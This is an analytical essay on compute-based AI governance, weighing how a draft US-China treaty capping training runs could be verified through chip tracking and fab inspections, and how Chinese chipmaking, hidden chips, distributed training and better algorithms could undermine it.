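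Under that draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 processors outside a monitored facility. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory to the data centre, and restrict research that makes training cheaper.

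An H100 running at 30 per cent of its peak speed does about 3 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Sixteen of them would take nearly seven years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, but 1,000 would take about 39 days. The plan therefore fails if inspectors miss even a fairly small data centre.

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraint, including losing the ability to track new chips. He rates this loss as difficult to reverse, since a country that has learned to make chips will not forget how. But he thinks it is unlikely soon, and that new chips are much easier to track than those already sold. Chipmaking is among the most complex industrial processes ever developed, and new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature.

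He describes a new way of making chips without huge factories as speculative, but he does not consider AI helping others to master the existing way, which requires no such invention. The decades he cites also show how long people took without much help from AI. His conclusion still fits the recent evidence, since SMIC has spent more than four years within the 7 nm family. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) includes how long a country would need to produce its own AI chips among its open questions.

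Barnett recommends keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspection. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on the draft agreement's rules for chip factories, also proposes stricter limits on equipment than on chips. Chips are useful for only a few years, but a factory can keep producing them for much longer, so a country could join the agreement, build a chip industry and then withdraw. Better AI would make this worse, because a country that withdrew would depend less on its foreign suppliers' engineers.

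### Tracking features and the time they need

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rates how ready each is. Governments could already use cloud providers' billing records, electricity monitoring and physical inspections. A treaty between rivals would benefit most from chips that count their own calculations or stop working without a valid licence, but nobody has yet built these to the necessary standard.

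Ansari cites an estimate that such features take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it then takes another four years for enough new chips to replace old ones. If work began in January 2027, the features would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can insist on them only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari calls this the "concentration dependency" and warns that the window for acting is narrowing.

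Ansari gives no date for when the window for governing AI through computing power might close, and the sources he cites disagree about how far behind China is. TSMC's rising market share suggests the window is not closing quickly. But part of it has already closed for China, because SMIC now makes Huawei's AI processors and no American rule can put a tracking circuit in them.

### If China builds a complete supply chain

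China is closer to having its own supply chain than any other country outside the American alliance. It makes 7 nm chips, has begun producing immersion DUV scanners and has an EUV prototype. Its government has told data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. But a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP finds that China's weak chipmaking equipment still leaves it with weaker chips and a dependence on foreign cloud services. AI seems likely to help least with equipment. The American alliance also has a gap in its supply chain, since China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips.

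If China completed its chip supply chain, the United States could no longer restrain Chinese AI by refusing to sell chips or threatening to switch them off. Tracking features in Nvidia's products would not cover the Chinese-made chips in China's data centres. China could also sell untracked chips to countries that the United States had refused to supply. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that restrictions could push China towards a separate supply chain and so weaken compute governance.

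A treaty could survive this better than export controls would, because the draft agreement relied on China accepting inspectors, not on denying it chips. Even a complete Chinese industry would probably make its advanced chips at a few large sites that each cost many billions of dollars. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge in *How to Catch a GPU* that nobody can build a secret fab for frontier AI chips today, because it would have to be so large and complex.

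The inspectors could use existing technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests placing people and cameras in fabs, interviewing employees and auditing inventories. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology, even under pessimistic assumptions.

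Inspectors would still have to follow wafers through a whole site rather than just count buildings. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge that can carry wafers between them. The United States had blacklisted one, but the other could still import equipment for older chips.

A fab could also hide chips by under-reporting its yield. Suppose it finishes 10,000 wafers of AI processors a month, with 65 on each wafer, and reports a yield of 40 per cent when the true figure is 42. It could then hide 13,000 chips a month, more than enough for a secret data centre that could break the treaty's limit within days. Inspectors could catch this by watching the final tests and the destruction of rejected chips. They could not rely on comparing the reported yield with an expected one, especially if AI was raising yields quickly.

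An inspector who checks a fab's machine logs would see some of the trade secrets that TSMC or SMIC most wants to protect, so chipmakers on both sides would press their governments to limit access. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a similar difficulty in the talks on banning nuclear tests. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive checks.

Putting tracking features into Chinese chips as well would not remove the need for inspectors. Ansari thinks the most serious threat from a state is a flaw inserted during design, manufacture or packaging, because it would affect every chip in a production run. China could insert such a flaw in chips from SMIC, and the United States in chips from Intel.

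### If many countries can make capable chips

The evidence for a wider spread of chipmaking is much weaker. Even Rapidus, which has government money, EUV machines and IBM's process, reportedly still lacks a working memory cell, and most countries have none of those advantages. ASML sells so few EUV machines that governments could count them even if they could no longer keep track of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking equipment alongside chips.

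Older machines offer a more plausible route. Fabs in several parts of the world already use immersion DUV scanners to make less advanced chips. If AI made the recipes easy to work out, some of those fabs could follow SMIC to 7 nm, provided they had enough scanners and could buy the etching and deposition machines. They would still struggle to get high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. They could use ordinary memory instead, and the slower chips that resulted might be good enough for a government that wanted AI outside the treaty.

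Counting would then become difficult for political as well as technical reasons. Suppose each chipmaking country has a 95 per cent chance of admitting inspectors. With three countries, the chance that all agree is 86 per cent, but with 20 it is 36 per cent. As a last resort, the commentary on the draft agreement suggests banning the production of new AI chips altogether. Inspectors would still have to visit every fab to check that it was not making them.

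Secret fabs would also become more feasible as developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, because a smaller and cruder fab could supply enough chips. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to lose track of hidden data centres before that happens. A fab is larger and easier to find than the data centre its chips would fill.

### Smuggling, scattered training and better algorithms

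The spread of chipmaking is one of several threats to the count. Barnett compares these threats by how hard they would be to undo, not by how likely they are.

| Threat | How it defeats the count | Barnett's view on undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled or hidden chips | Governments lose track of chips already sold | Difficult |
| New chipmakers | Chips come from fabs that nobody monitors | Difficult |
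| Training spread over many sites | Each site stays below the size limit | Difficult |
| More efficient algorithms | Dangerous training needs fewer chips | Almost impossible |

Hidden chips are already a problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is about five times the number of chips the American government thought Huawei could make in 2025. For now, governments would gain more from finding existing chips than from worrying about new chipmakers.

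Smaller data centres are harder to find. Satellites can usually spot the cooling equipment of a site with 10,000 H100 chips, which draws about 10 megawatts. A site with 1,000 has coolers like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study using public data, so intelligence agencies may do better. Concealment would make all these sites harder to find.

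Developers could also divide training among sites that are each too small to need monitoring. Under the draft agreement's limit, 63 sites with 16 H100s each would together have about 1,000. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues thought training on large numbers of scattered gaming processors was technically infeasible. By April 2026, start-ups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections on several continents, according to Ansari. These are much smaller than frontier models, and nobody knows whether the method can keep up with them. If it can, governments would have to lower the limit or search for suspicious internet traffic.

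Better algorithms look like the greatest threat to governing AI by counting chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 1,000 chips today would take about 37 after three years, with the same training time. At the fastest, it would take 17 after one year, barely above the draft agreement's limit. If AI raised a Chinese fab's yield enough to make 50 per cent more chips, algorithms improving threefold a year would give every developer the same benefit in under five months. AI is also likely to speed up research on algorithms before it speeds up chipmaking.

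*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) responds to the point about algorithms. It argues that developers with the most chips can use better algorithms too, so they should stay ahead and use their stronger models to build defences. Governments might then need to control only the most advanced developers at any given time. Barnett's plan does not allow for this, because he thinks models above a certain level of ability are dangerous even if someone else has a better one.

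If the reply is right, small hidden data centres matter less, and the number of advanced chips each country can make matters more. China catching up in chipmaking would then threaten compute governance more than Barnett's paper implies. If China had its own supply of advanced chips, some of the most advanced AI developers could be based there, and rules that reached only companies supplied by TSMC would not cover them.
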